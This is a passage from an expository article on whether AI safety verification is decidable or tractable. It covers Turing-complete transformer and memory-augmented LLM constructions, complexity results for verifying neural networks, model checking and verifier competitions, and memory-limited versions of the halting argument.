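After three steps the star has moved from c to b. In a queue of $n$ symbols, a move to the left takes $n-1$ steps. A move to the right takes $n(n-1)^2+n+1$ steps in the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, because the star has to travel almost all the way round while other markers record where it began. With 100 symbols, that is 99 steps to the left and 980,201 to the right.

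A queue that loses one token and gains one token at every step never gets longer, so to simulate a tape of unlimited length, the system must sometimes add two tokens in one step. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote out 2,027 rules for such a queue that together simulate a universal Turing machine. They then found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

A later version, in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), needed 1,857 rules, and an openly available Llama 4 model followed them all. Of these, 1,843 add one symbol and only 14 add two. Without those 14, the stored text could never grow, so for any given input the system would have finitely many states.

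Lewandowski and colleagues also showed that untrained networks with random weights could follow all the rules. They trained only a code that translates the rules' symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. Universality in these experiments therefore does not come from anything the model has learned. The model supplies a finite table of rules, and the text outside its window serves as the unlimited memory.

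A system that appends one token per step is a difficult case for the finite-state objection. On a given input of $n$ tokens, it has at most $V^n$ possible texts, so it must halt or repeat one of them. But no single finite automaton covers inputs of every length, so the objection's applicability depends on whether a safety question is about one input length or all of them.

### A window that grows with the problem

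Instead of storing text outside the window, one can make the window longer. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang worked out exactly how much power this gives a transformer of constant size and precision that may write as many intermediate tokens as it likes. WINDOW$[s(n)]$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve if its window, for inputs of length $n$, is proportional to $s(n)$. SPACE$[s(n)]$ is the class that a Turing machine can solve with a tape of that length. Their theorem is that for every non-decreasing $s(n)\ge n$,

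$$\mathrm{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathrm{SPACE}[s(n)].$$

In one half of the proof, a Turing machine imitates the transformer by keeping the latest $s(n)$ tokens on its tape. It computes the next token in a workspace of similar size, appends it to the tape and erases the oldest token.

For the other half, Li and Wang first turn the Turing machine into a Post machine, which has a queue in place of a tape. They pad the input so that the queue always has exactly $s(n)$ entries, and they use the window as the queue. Each token records a queue symbol and the machine's internal state at that moment. To compute the next token, the transformer needs the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest one. A positional encoding, which is information added to a token about its place in the window, gives the oldest token the number 2, the newest the number 1 and all others 0. The attention mechanism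 selects the token with the highest number and retrieves its symbol. The transformer already has the newest token's state, because it computes its output at that position. A small feed-forward network then looks up the symbol and the state in the machine's transition table.

One layer with one attention head is enough for this. For a longer window, the only change Li and Wang make to the parameters is which place receives the number 2.

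Many earlier proofs required a window long enough for the whole transcript of a computation. Under this theorem, the window only has to match the memory that the computation needs, which can be far less. For example, counting to $2^{100}$ in binary takes about 100 cells of tape but more than $10^{30}$ steps. However, the transformer may have to write about $s(n)$ tokens for each step of the Turing machine, because simulating one step can require a full rotation of the queue.

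A follow-up by Li and Wang (2025), *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, almost removes this slowdown. If the Turing machine has $k$ tapes, and $K$ is the number of the transformer's layers times the number of attention heads per layer, then each step takes a number of tokens proportional to at most $s(n)^{6k/K}$. For two tapes and $K=6{,}000$, which is in the range of large current models, the exponent is 0.002. These proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The link between window and tape therefore does not depend on the simulation being extremely slow.

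### A claim about transformers and its correction

In the first version of his blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, the neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour (2023) wrote that it was "easy to prove that transformers aren't Turing-complete", because a finite-state machine could simulate any transformer. He later added a note saying that this was false. The issue was the difference between a fixed and a growing window.

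Akhlaghpour explained that he had mistakenly assumed every transformer has a built-in maximum window, just as an ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs. But an attention layer compares and averages however many tokens there are, using the same weights each time, so the weights set no maximum. A model may do badly on texts much longer than those it was trained on, but it can still process them. Since a growing text can store information, he concluded that transformers might be Turing complete after all.

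He did not say that they are. He judged that five of the sixteen papers he reviewed wrongly claim Turing completeness for their models. Eight others, with some overlap, do describe Turing-complete models, but he thought these differ from transformers in critical ways.

The correction is right about the transformer as an architecture, meaning the weights and the rule for applying them to a text. A company that limits a model to 100,000 tokens adds a maximum that the architecture lacks. Akhlaghpour's original argument works for that product as long as no other memory is attached. Cui and colleagues, whose paper his post inspired, therefore treat the maximum window as part of every deployed system.

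Even without a maximum window, a transformer can use text as working memory only if it rereads its own output. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies transformers as recognisers, which read a string and accept or reject it. It gives an upper bound on the size of a finite automaton that recognises the same strings as a given fixed-precision transformer. The bound comes from translating the transformer into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events, and then into an automaton. So Akhlaghpour's original claim also holds for fixed-precision transformers that only read, but not for those that write and reread a text of unlimited length.

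### Memory outside the model

Agents usually have more than a context window, since they can save notes, search databases and run code. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), an early experiment with external memory, starts from the objection's premise that a deterministic model which reads strings of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton. It then connects such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a dictionary, a store in which each name has a value, without changing the model's weights.

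The system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. It has one prompt for each state, and the dictionary stores the tape, the position of the head and the prompt to use next. In state A, for example, a machine that reads 0 writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. Suppose the head is at cell 42, which contains a 0. The software inserts this 0 into the prompt for state A and sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs instructions to write 0 in the current cell, add one to the head position and load the prompt for state B. The software follows them, which moves the head to cell 43.

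The model's input is one of 15 prompts with one of two symbols, and never includes the number 42 or any other part of the tape. In one state the symbol makes no difference, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tested them all, and the model gave the right output every time, though he reports that the prompts were hard to get right and that some other models failed. Because the model is deterministic in this set-up, these tests establish that the simulation is correct for every tape and any number of steps.

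All the unlimited memory is in the dictionary. Schuurmans states as a condition that the dictionary can grow without limit, but a real computer limits its size. The dispute is therefore about whether that limit is part of the system.

### Storage that can be extended

Some agents can write files and rent more storage when they need it. A defender of the finite-state objection can answer that all the storage on Earth is still finite. Even if each of the Earth's roughly $10^{50}$ atoms stored a bit, $B$ would be at most $10^{50}$, and such an agent would have at most $2^{10^{50}}$ states.

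This answer is correct, and it doesn't require anyone to know exactly how much storage there is. A verifier could check the agent for one bit of storage, then for two, and so on up to $10^{50}$ bits, which is a finite task. Switching to a computer with more memory, as Akhlaghpour suggests when he sets hardware limits aside, doesn't change the answer, because the new computer is finite too. Yodaiken's argument about swapping disks also applies here.

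The reply is that this bound is of the wrong kind, because it depends on how much storage the agent will have. An engineer who verifies an agent has its code, weights and permissions, but doesn't know this amount. It also changes during operation, as the owner buys more space or other users fill it up. The agent may get a disk-full error one day and not the next, and may act differently as a result. The two-counter program with the wrapped counter showed that the same program can be safe with one amount of memory and unsafe with another, so a verification result may not hold once the amount of storage changes.

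Theorists face a similar problem. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) points out that choosing a fixed window requires assuming a memory limit, which may not be known beforehand. Even a known limit is set by whichever input of a given length needs the most memory. The paper instead lets the window grow as each computation requires.

The planetary bound also makes the system much larger than the agent. If $B$ includes every disk the agent might use, the finite automaton includes other people's files and whatever programs can change them. To know which state follows which, a verifier would need a description of all these programs and the people who use them. So step 1 is true of agents with extensible storage, but nobody has designed or could describe the finite machine it refers to.

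Designers can avoid the problem by building a storage limit into the system. If an agent has a disk of 10 gigabytes and no other storage, the disk adds 80 billion bits to $B$, and the objection applies without appeal to the size of the Earth. For the limit to hold, the agent must have no other place to leave information for itself, such as an email account or a public web page. The software that enforces the limit also becomes part of the system and needs verifying too.

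The verifier can instead leave the storage outside the system and treat everything the agent reads from it as input. The agent is then a finite automaton again, however much storage it rents, and the verifier checks whether any sequence of inputs could lead to harm. If none could, the agent is safe with any amount of storage, and the verifier doesn't need to know $B$.

The drawback is that the verifier must allow for files that the agent would never have written. Suppose that in Schuurmans's simulation the current state is inside the system and the tape is outside. Starting in state A, the machine halts if it reads five 0s and then two 1s, so the check soon finds that halting is possible. It doesn't determine whether the machine ever reads those symbols from a particular tape, which is a much harder question. The same difficulty can arise with an ordinary agent that makes a payment only if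 its notes include the customer's approval, and writes such a note only after an approval. If the file always returns what the agent wrote, every payment follows an approval. But a verifier that treats the file as arbitrary input must allow for a note that appears without an approval, so it will report the agent as unsafe.

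## What replaces undecidability: the cost of checking a finite system

If a system has a fixed amount of memory, a search through its configurations always ends, but it may take far too long. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory an algorithm needs grow with the length of its input. For a verifier, that input is a description of the system, and the same system can have a short description or a very long one.

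### Listed states and described states

One way to describe a finite automaton is to list all its states and the arrows between them. Searching for an unsafe state then takes time proportional to the length of the list, because the search follows each arrow at most once. Bollig notes that this linear bound holds even for automata that read infinite inputs and accept if they pass through a final state infinitely often.

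People describe a neural network by its weights and code rather than by listing every state and arrow. Weights and code are succinct descriptions, meaning that they are far shorter than the list of states they define. The two-unit network with 16 states and 32 arrows needs only two short equations and a rule for reading a 1. The recurrent network with 1,000 hidden values has up to $10^{4816}$ states but only about a million weights, which fit into 2 megabytes. Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, a problem that verification researchers call state explosion.

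The search takes time linear in the length of the list of states but exponential in the number of bits of memory. Reachability for finite automata is easy when measured against the length of the list, but that does not help a verifier that receives a network's weights. The verifier needs an algorithm that works from this short description without visiting every state.

### Why reachability is PSPACE-complete

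Such an algorithm can at least save memory. A checker can store only the network's current configuration and a step counter. At each step it guesses an input symbol, runs the network once to compute the next configuration, and overwrites the old one. If an unsafe state is reachable, some sequence of guesses reaches it within $2^B$ steps, because a shortest path never visits the same configuration twice. The checker can therefore stop after $2^B$ steps. The configuration and the counter take about $2B$ bits, and running the network needs some additional workspace.

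Real computers cannot guess, but Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an ordinary algorithm can replace the guesses if it may use the square of the memory. To find out whether a path of at most 16 steps leads from (0,0) to (1,1) in the two-unit network, the algorithm tries every configuration as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether the network can get there from (0,0) in at most 8 steps, and from there to (1,1) in at most 8 more. It checks each of these shorter paths in the same way, with limits of 4, 2 and finally 1 step. The configuration (2,2) works as a halfway point because the network reaches it four steps after (0,0) and reaches (1,1) two steps later.

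The algorithm can reuse the memory from the first half of a path when it checks the second half, so it stores only one halfway point for each level of halving. For a system with 100 bits of memory, there are 100 levels and the halfway points take up 10,000 bits in total, while a list of all states would have about $10^{30}$ entries. Saving memory this way takes more time. Even for the two-unit network, whose graph has only 32 arrows, the algorithm may have to check about a million single steps. For 100 bits, the number rises to about $10^{3040}$.

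PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Reachability for networks is in this class by Savitch's method. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE.

Reachability is PSPACE-hard because a recurrent ReLU network can simulate any Turing machine whose tape has only $S$ squares. For each square, a few neurons record its symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. After each step, the record for a square depends only on the previous records for that square and its two neighbours. This dependence is a finite table, the same for every square, so a block of ReLU neurons of fixed size can compute it. For instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ is 1 if the bits $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and $1-x$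 reverses a bit. A network with $S$ copies of this block simulates the machine, and it reaches a halting configuration exactly when the machine halts. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore quickly solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory.

Schilling and Zimmermann's network stores a machine's entire memory in two unlimited counters, whereas this one spreads a limited tape over $S$ groups of neurons that hold only zeros and ones. Limiting the memory makes the undecidable problem PSPACE-complete, but the network can still carry out any computation that fits in its memory.

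### One pass through a feed-forward network

A network that classifies an image runs only once, so the verifier only has to determine whether some allowed input produces a bad output, without searching for a path. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this problem is NP-complete for quantised networks when the precision is fixed and the specification consists of linear conditions, such as "output 1 is greater than output 2". Quantised networks store and compute numbers with few bits.

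NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the bad input, and checking it takes one run of the network. A "no" means that the network is safe, and it need not have such a certificate.

The proof that the problem is NP-hard turns logical formulas into networks. Consider the clause "A or B or not C", and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false. The sum $s=a+b+(1-c)$ counts how many parts of the clause are true, and

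$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. If a formula has $n$ such clauses, one more neuron adds up their values, subtracts $n-1$ and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if every clause is true. Further neurons detect inputs other than 0 and 1 so that the specification can exclude them. Finding an input that makes the last neuron output 1 then amounts to finding values that make the formula true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The weights are so simple that almost any number format can represent them exactly.

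Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that the same verification problem is also NP-complete for networks that compute with exact fractions. Their certificate records which neurons are active. This fixes every ReLU as either the identity or zero, leaving a linear program that a verifier can solve in polynomial time. The finite-state objection therefore makes little difference for a single pass, because the idealised problem was already decidable and replacing exact fractions with a few bits does not make it easier in the worst case.

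### A number format as a succinct description

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, and concluded that it is harder than verifying idealised ones. Their specifications use bit-vector logic, which can refer to the individual bits of a network's outputs.

The proof encodes formulas with "for all" and "there exists", such as the statement that for all $x$ and $y$ there is a $z$ that is true exactly when both $x$ and $y$ are true. There are four combinations of $x$ and $y$, so the network uses four-bit numbers, with one bit for each combination. It always outputs 0011 for $x$ and 0101 for $y$. Its output for $z$ depends on its input, and the specification compares the three numbers bit by bit. The input that makes $z$ equal to 0001 satisfies the specification, so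 the statement is true. Deciding such statements in general is PSPACE-complete.

With 30 "for all" variables, the numbers must be $2^{30}$ bits wide. But the verifier's input contains only the width, written in ten digits as 1,073,741,824, so the number format is itself a succinct description.

The theorems of Alsmann and colleagues show that the jump from NP to PSPACE requires both bit-vector specifications and a format width given as a separate number. If the network's weights are already stored in the given format, so that a wider format makes the description longer, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-vector specifications. It is also NP-complete with linear specifications when the width is given separately. Alsmann and colleagues are therefore right that quantisation does not explain the jump, but they attribute it to the richer specification language, which is not enough on its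 own.

For that case, Alsmann and colleagues also proved that verification with fixed-point numbers needs no more than PSPACE. They built an automaton that reads the network's inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting with the last, and tracks carries as in school arithmetic. The automaton has too many states to list, but each state has a short description, so a verifier can search it one state at a time. They credit this bound for succinctly described graphs to Hana Galperin and Avi Wigderson. Whether general floating-point numbers need more is open, because the automaton must store many bits to align numbers of very different sizes.

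The PSPACE result has little bearing on networks that use 8 or 16 bits, because it depends on writing the number of bits compactly, which saves little space when the number is so small. Henzinger and colleagues also note that their logic can express more than the usual specifications require.

### Transformers that read inputs of any length

Limited precision makes a bigger difference for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders that read a text and accept or reject it, and considers the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. This is a safety question if the accepted texts are the dangerous ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can solve the problem for all encoders of an idealised class.

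In their proof, the text lists coloured tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The encoder works out each tile's row and column from its position in the text, uses attention to compare the tile with its neighbours, and accepts only if all neighbouring tiles fit together. Successive rows can record the successive contents of a Turing machine's tape, so whether a complete tiling exists is undecidable. The encoder only checks a transcript of the machine's run and never runs the machine itself. The transcript can be as long as necessary because the text has no maximum length.

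To find the right neighbours, the encoder needs exact position numbers, which get larger as the text gets longer. Precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length is enough for this, and the problem stays undecidable. If the number of bits is fixed, the encoder can no longer tell all positions apart. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is in NEXPTIME if such an encoder also uses position codes that repeat periodically. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may both be exponentially long.

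The certificate is an accepted text. The main step in the proof is to show that if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. One can cut passages from a longer text without changing the encoder's result. Rabin and Scott used the same idea to shorten an automaton's inputs, but here the length of each cut must also be a multiple of the period so that the remaining tokens keep their position codes. With arbitrary position codes, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

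A context window makes checking easier. Sälzer and colleagues show that if texts may have at most $n$ tokens, and complexity is measured in $n$ itself, the problem is in NP for every encoder that runs in polynomial time. A dangerous prompt of up to 100,000 tokens serves as a certificate, because running the model on it confirms the danger. The problem is also in NP for a deterministic model that writes an answer until its window is full, because the model runs at most $n$ times. The complexity rises to PSPACE if the system then discards or summarises old text and continues indefinitely.

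### Transformers that count

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* studies transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties by picking the leftmost or the rightmost position. The paper proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

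The proof again uses a text that records a computation, but now each square of the tape has an address. With four-bit addresses, a row begins with 0000, a symbol and a separator, then 0001, another symbol and a separator, and so on to 1111. At each separator, the transformer attends to the previous separator and checks that the address has gone up by one. It also attends to the most recent earlier position with the same address, which is the same square one row above. With $n$-bit addresses, it can therefore check every step of a machine with a tape of $2^n$ squares, although the transformer's size is polynomial in $n$.

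One machine of this kind uses its tape as a binary counter with $2^n$ digits and accepts only after counting from all zeros to all ones. This takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps, and the shortest text that the transformer accepts must record every step. For $n=10$, the counter has 1,024 digits and the text is more than $10^{308}$ symbols long.

Rabin and Scott's bound on the shortest accepted input implies that an automaton equivalent to this transformer needs more than $10^{308}$ states. Such transformers can be doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent automata. They can also be exponentially smaller than any equivalent fixed-precision recurrent network, because a recurrent network with $2^{2^n}$ states needs at least $2^n$ bits of memory.

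Deciding whether two unique-hard-attention transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, but a small change in the architecture can make verification easier. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost, deciding whether the transformer accepts any text at all is in NEXPTIME. The counting construction has to find the most recent match, so it requires breaking ties in favour of the rightmost position instead.

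No deployed model has a window of $10^{308}$ tokens. The EXPSPACE result is about fixed-precision transformers that can read texts of any length, so it does not apply to the fixed systems that the finite-state objection is about. It does show that limiting precision but not the window can leave a problem that is decidable but extremely hard.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* gives the known order of the classes, from smallest to largest:

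$$\mathrm{P}\subseteq\mathrm{NP}\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}\subseteq\mathrm{EXP}\subseteq\mathrm{NEXPTIME}\subseteq\mathrm{EXPSPACE}.$$

EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The symbol $\subseteq$ allows neighbouring classes to be equal, but they cannot all be equal. Theorems from the 1960s show that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and that some can be solved with exponential memory but not with polynomial memory. P therefore differs from EXP and every class above EXP, and PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE.

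| Question | Complexity | Is a polynomial-time algorithm impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a listed automaton reach a bad state? | Linear time | No |
| Does a feed-forward network of fixed precision give a bad output for some input? | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP |
| Can a recurrent network of fixed precision reach a bad state? | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Does a fixed-precision encoder with arbitrary position codes accept any text? | NEXPTIME-hard | Yes |
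| Does a unique-hard-attention transformer accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete | Yes |

The answers in the last two rows don't depend on any unproved assumption. Any algorithm for checking unique-hard-attention transformers will need exponential memory, and therefore at least exponential time, on some of them. The stronger claim in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, that every algorithm needs doubly exponential time, depends on further assumptions.

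The second and third rows apply to the fixed systems of the finite-state objection, and the answers there depend on conjectures. Almost all complexity theorists believe that P differs from PSPACE, and a proof that P differs from NP would settle this too. Neither has been proved, so these theorems do not establish that checking a finite network is intractable. They also describe how the worst case grows as systems get larger, so they give no running time for any one network.

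### Checking more states than anyone can list

For decades, verification tools have handled large sets of states at once instead of visiting states one by one, so a large number of states does not by itself make verification hopeless.

In symbolic model checking, a formula stands for a set of states. For a system with 1,000 bits of memory, the formula "the first bit is 0" describes $2^{999}$ states. Many tools store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, in which each node tests one bit and has one exit for 0 and another for 1. A diagram for "the number of 1s is even" needs at most two nodes per bit, because it only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. For 1,000 bits, this diagram has 1,999 nodes and describes about $5\times10^{300}$ states. The tool starts with the diagram for the initial states, computes a diagram for all their successors in one operation, and repeats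 this until no new states appear.

In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used this method to check a pipelined circuit with more than $10^{20}$ states. Checking that many states one at a time, at a million per second, would take about three million years. The method works when the set of reachable states is regular enough for a small diagram to represent. It can fail badly for arithmetic. Randal Bryant, who developed the diagrams, proved that they grow exponentially for the multiplication of two variable numbers, which transformers do constantly in their attention layers.

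Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids these diagrams. It encodes the first $k$ steps of a system as one logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For six steps of the two-unit network, the formula has 34 variables, with four bits for each of seven configurations and one bit for each of six inputs. Any solution is a run that reaches (1,1), such as the one with the input 010100. The formula for five steps has no solution, which proves that no unsafe run is that short. Proving that a system is safe forever requires either a $k$ large enough to cover every reachable state or an invariant.

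Henzinger and colleagues applied a related method to a single pass through a quantised network with 52,650 parameters of 6 bits each, which recognised handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. They checked whether small changes to any or all of the pixels could change the network's answer. If each pixel can change by one step up or down, it has up to three possible values, so each check covers up to $10^{374}$ images. Their tool completed all 99 of these one-step checks. For changes of up to four steps, it completed 54 of 97, while an earlier way of writing the formula completed only one with the same solver.

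Across all the digit checks that finished, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 seconds. The number of possible images was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Most of the gain came from calculating in advance which neurons could not switch between active and inactive, and simplifying the formula accordingly. The tool completed 318 checks in total with this simplification, compared with 88 without it.

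### Bounds in place of states

That advance calculation is an example of abstraction, which replaces exact values with ranges that are certain to contain them. Bollig gives a small network that shows how this works and where it loses information. It has three hidden neurons and computes the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs at most 1. The second also outputs at most 1, and the third outputs 0. These ranges prove only that the output is at most 2. The bound is too loose because it doesn't account for a large $x_2$ making the first neuron's output small.

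Better tools keep such connections by using linear functions of the inputs as bounds. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never greater than $(z+1)/2$. The last two terms of the network add up to $x_2$, so the output is at most

$$\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+x_2=\frac{x_1+x_2+1}{2}\le 1.5.$$

This one calculation covers every pair of inputs, whether there are a hundred or infinitely many.

To prove that the output never exceeds 1, the verifier can consider two cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the first neuron is active and the output is $x_1$. Otherwise that neuron is inactive and the output is $x_2$. Neither can exceed 1. Combining bounds with case splits in this way is called branch and bound. With $n$ neurons that could be active or inactive, there may be $2^n$ cases, which is how the NP-hardness appears in practice. But once the bounds prove that a case is safe, the tool can skip all its subcases,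 so it often checks far fewer than $2^n$.

### The current scale of neural network verifiers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the latest annual competition use branch and bound with linear bounds. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often about 100 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, solved 3,108.

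Many of the tasks are easy. A deliberately simple entrant, which looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting into cases, solved 1,551 of them. Verifiers can have bugs, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. To catch bugs, they also include 100 networks built from logical formulas whose answers they know in advance.

The oldest benchmark shows how much the methods have improved. It consists of 186 questions about small networks, with five inputs and 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. If each input is a 32-bit number, such a network has up to $10^{48}$ possible inputs. When researchers first posed the questions, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each.

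The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The two leading tools solved 20 of 21 tasks about image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs could vary. For image classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 variable inputs, the winner solved 80% of the tasks. In a benchmark designed to include very hard cases, the winner solved 63%.

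Large language models are still far too large for these tools to verify. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because larger ones are too difficult to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times as big. Ladner and colleagues also describe a benchmark for classifying sentences, but its networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Its designers suggest using such verified networks as filters in front of larger language systems.

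Most of the competition's tasks concern a single pass through a network, usually over idealised real numbers. A separate competition, which Sasaki (2026) describes as complementary, covers systems in which a network runs repeatedly. An invariant can turn a repeated-run problem into a single-pass one, and one of the single-pass benchmarks does this for simple control tasks. A second network, called a safety certificate, marks some of the system's states as safe. To prove that the marked states form an invariant, the verifier only has to check one step of the system. The benchmark contains 12 such certificates for systems with two to six variables. The leading tools proved six of them correct and found errors in the other six.

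## A verifier with limited memory: what survives of the halting argument

The verifier that checks a finite system also runs on a finite computer. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use this to answer the finite-state objection. They accept that real computers are finite automata, but reply that checking any finite computer takes a "much bigger" one, which takes a still bigger one to check, and so on without end. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), repeats the argument.

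The undecidability claim relies on a judge, a program that takes an AI model's input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A model counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. This property depends only on the model's input-output behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

Melo and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an adversary, a model that contains the verifier's code. Like the program G in the halting proof, the adversary runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. It has to be at least as big as the verifier inside it, which is why the argument leads to ever bigger computers. But this does not establish how much bigger each one has to be.

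### The adversary with a memory limit

Suppose a verifier V uses at most $S$ bits of memory. One can write a program D that runs V on D's own text, does something unsafe if V returns "safe", and otherwise stops without doing anything. D can read its own text from the part of memory that stores its code. This text never changes, so it does not count towards D's memory. D needs $S$ bits to run V and a few more to act on the verdict, say $S+10$ in total.

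If V returns "safe", D is unsafe, and if V returns "unsafe", D is safe. If V runs forever or runs out of memory, D does nothing unsafe, but V has failed to establish this. So no verifier with $S$ bits is right about every program with $S+10$ bits. Turing's argument therefore still applies when memory is limited, but its conclusion is weaker. A verifier for all programs of a given size may exist, but it needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

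D has finitely many configurations and reads no input, so a verifier with enough extra memory can classify it by simulating it. But that larger verifier fails on a different program, which contains the larger verifier.

The same construction works when V's time is limited instead of its memory. If V always answers within an hour, D runs for slightly more than an hour, and V is wrong about D. So no verifier for arbitrary programs can be much faster than running them.

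The space and time hierarchy theorems generalize this argument. The space hierarchy theorem applies to any memory limit $f(n)$ that a machine can compute within that limit, where $n$ is the length of the input and $f(n)$ is at least $\log n$. For each such limit, some problem can be solved with memory proportional to $f(n)$ but not with memory that grows more slowly. The proof uses a machine that reads the text of another machine, simulates it within the limit and gives the opposite answer. In a version that counts individual bits, the larger machine needs only slightly more than a logarithmic number of extra bits. For a gigabyte of memory, the logarithm is about 33. The time hierarchy theorem, which Richard Stearns and Juris Hartmanis proved in 1965, requires a somewhat larger gap because simulating another machine step by step takes extra time.

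These theorems do not prove that checking a program with $B$ bits of memory takes exponential time. A verifier that could do it in $B^2$ steps might use up to $B^2$ bits of memory, and the adversary containing it would then also need about $B^2$ bits. That would make the adversary too big to be one of the programs the verifier is meant to handle, so there would be no contradiction. This is one reason it is so hard to settle whether P equals PSPACE.

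### How much memory a checker needs

The repeated-configuration argument shows that if a deterministic machine with $B$ bits of memory and no input has not halted within $2^B$ steps, it never will. The simplest checker therefore runs the machine for that many steps, keeping one copy of its memory and a $B$-bit step counter. This takes about $2B$ bits, plus a small workspace for carrying out each step.

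Some popular accounts instead give the checker a table with one bit for every possible state, to record which ones the machine has visited, although the checker does not need such a table. Gordon (2010), in *[Theory] Halting problem*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, calculates that the checker needs $2^n$ bits for a program with $n$ bits of memory. The undated web page *Halting problem* applies the same idea to a processor with 40 bits of registers and no other memory, and then to a desktop computer with 4 gigabytes. It concludes that checking the desktop computer would take at least $2^{2^{64}}$ bits. The table would actually need far fewer, because 4 gigabytes are $2^{35}$ bits, which gives $2^{2^{35}}$ possible states and one table entry for each.

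| Memory of the machine | Table of visited states | Checker with a counter | Longest check at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 137 gigabytes | 80 bits | 18 minutes |
| 80 bits | $1.5\times10^{14}$ gigabytes | 160 bits | 38 million years |
| 4 gigabytes | $2^{2^{35}}$ bits | 8 gigabytes | about $10^{10{,}300{,}000{,}000}$ years |

Twice the memory is therefore enough, so the checker does not need the "much bigger computer" that Melo and colleagues describe. They are right about time, at least for this checker, because an 80-bit machine can run for up to $2^{80}$ steps, about $1.2\times10^{24}$, before it repeats a configuration. More processors would not help with simulating a single run, because each step needs the result of the one before.

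The table's one advantage is that the checker can stop as soon as a state repeats. In a 1996 Usenet discussion, *halting is weak?* (Abraham and Naylor, 1996), William Naylor showed how to get most of this benefit without storing a table. His checker saves the current state and runs the machine for one step, then saves the new state and runs it for two steps, then four, then eight, comparing each new state with the saved one. In the two-unit network without inputs, it saves (0,0), then (3,0), then (0,3), and finds (0,3) again after seven steps in all. The simple checker would run for 16 steps. Naylor's method needs about $3B$ bits, for two copies of the machine's memory and a counter. Another participant, Matthias Blume, replied that the method was still useless in practice because nobody could wait for the worst case.

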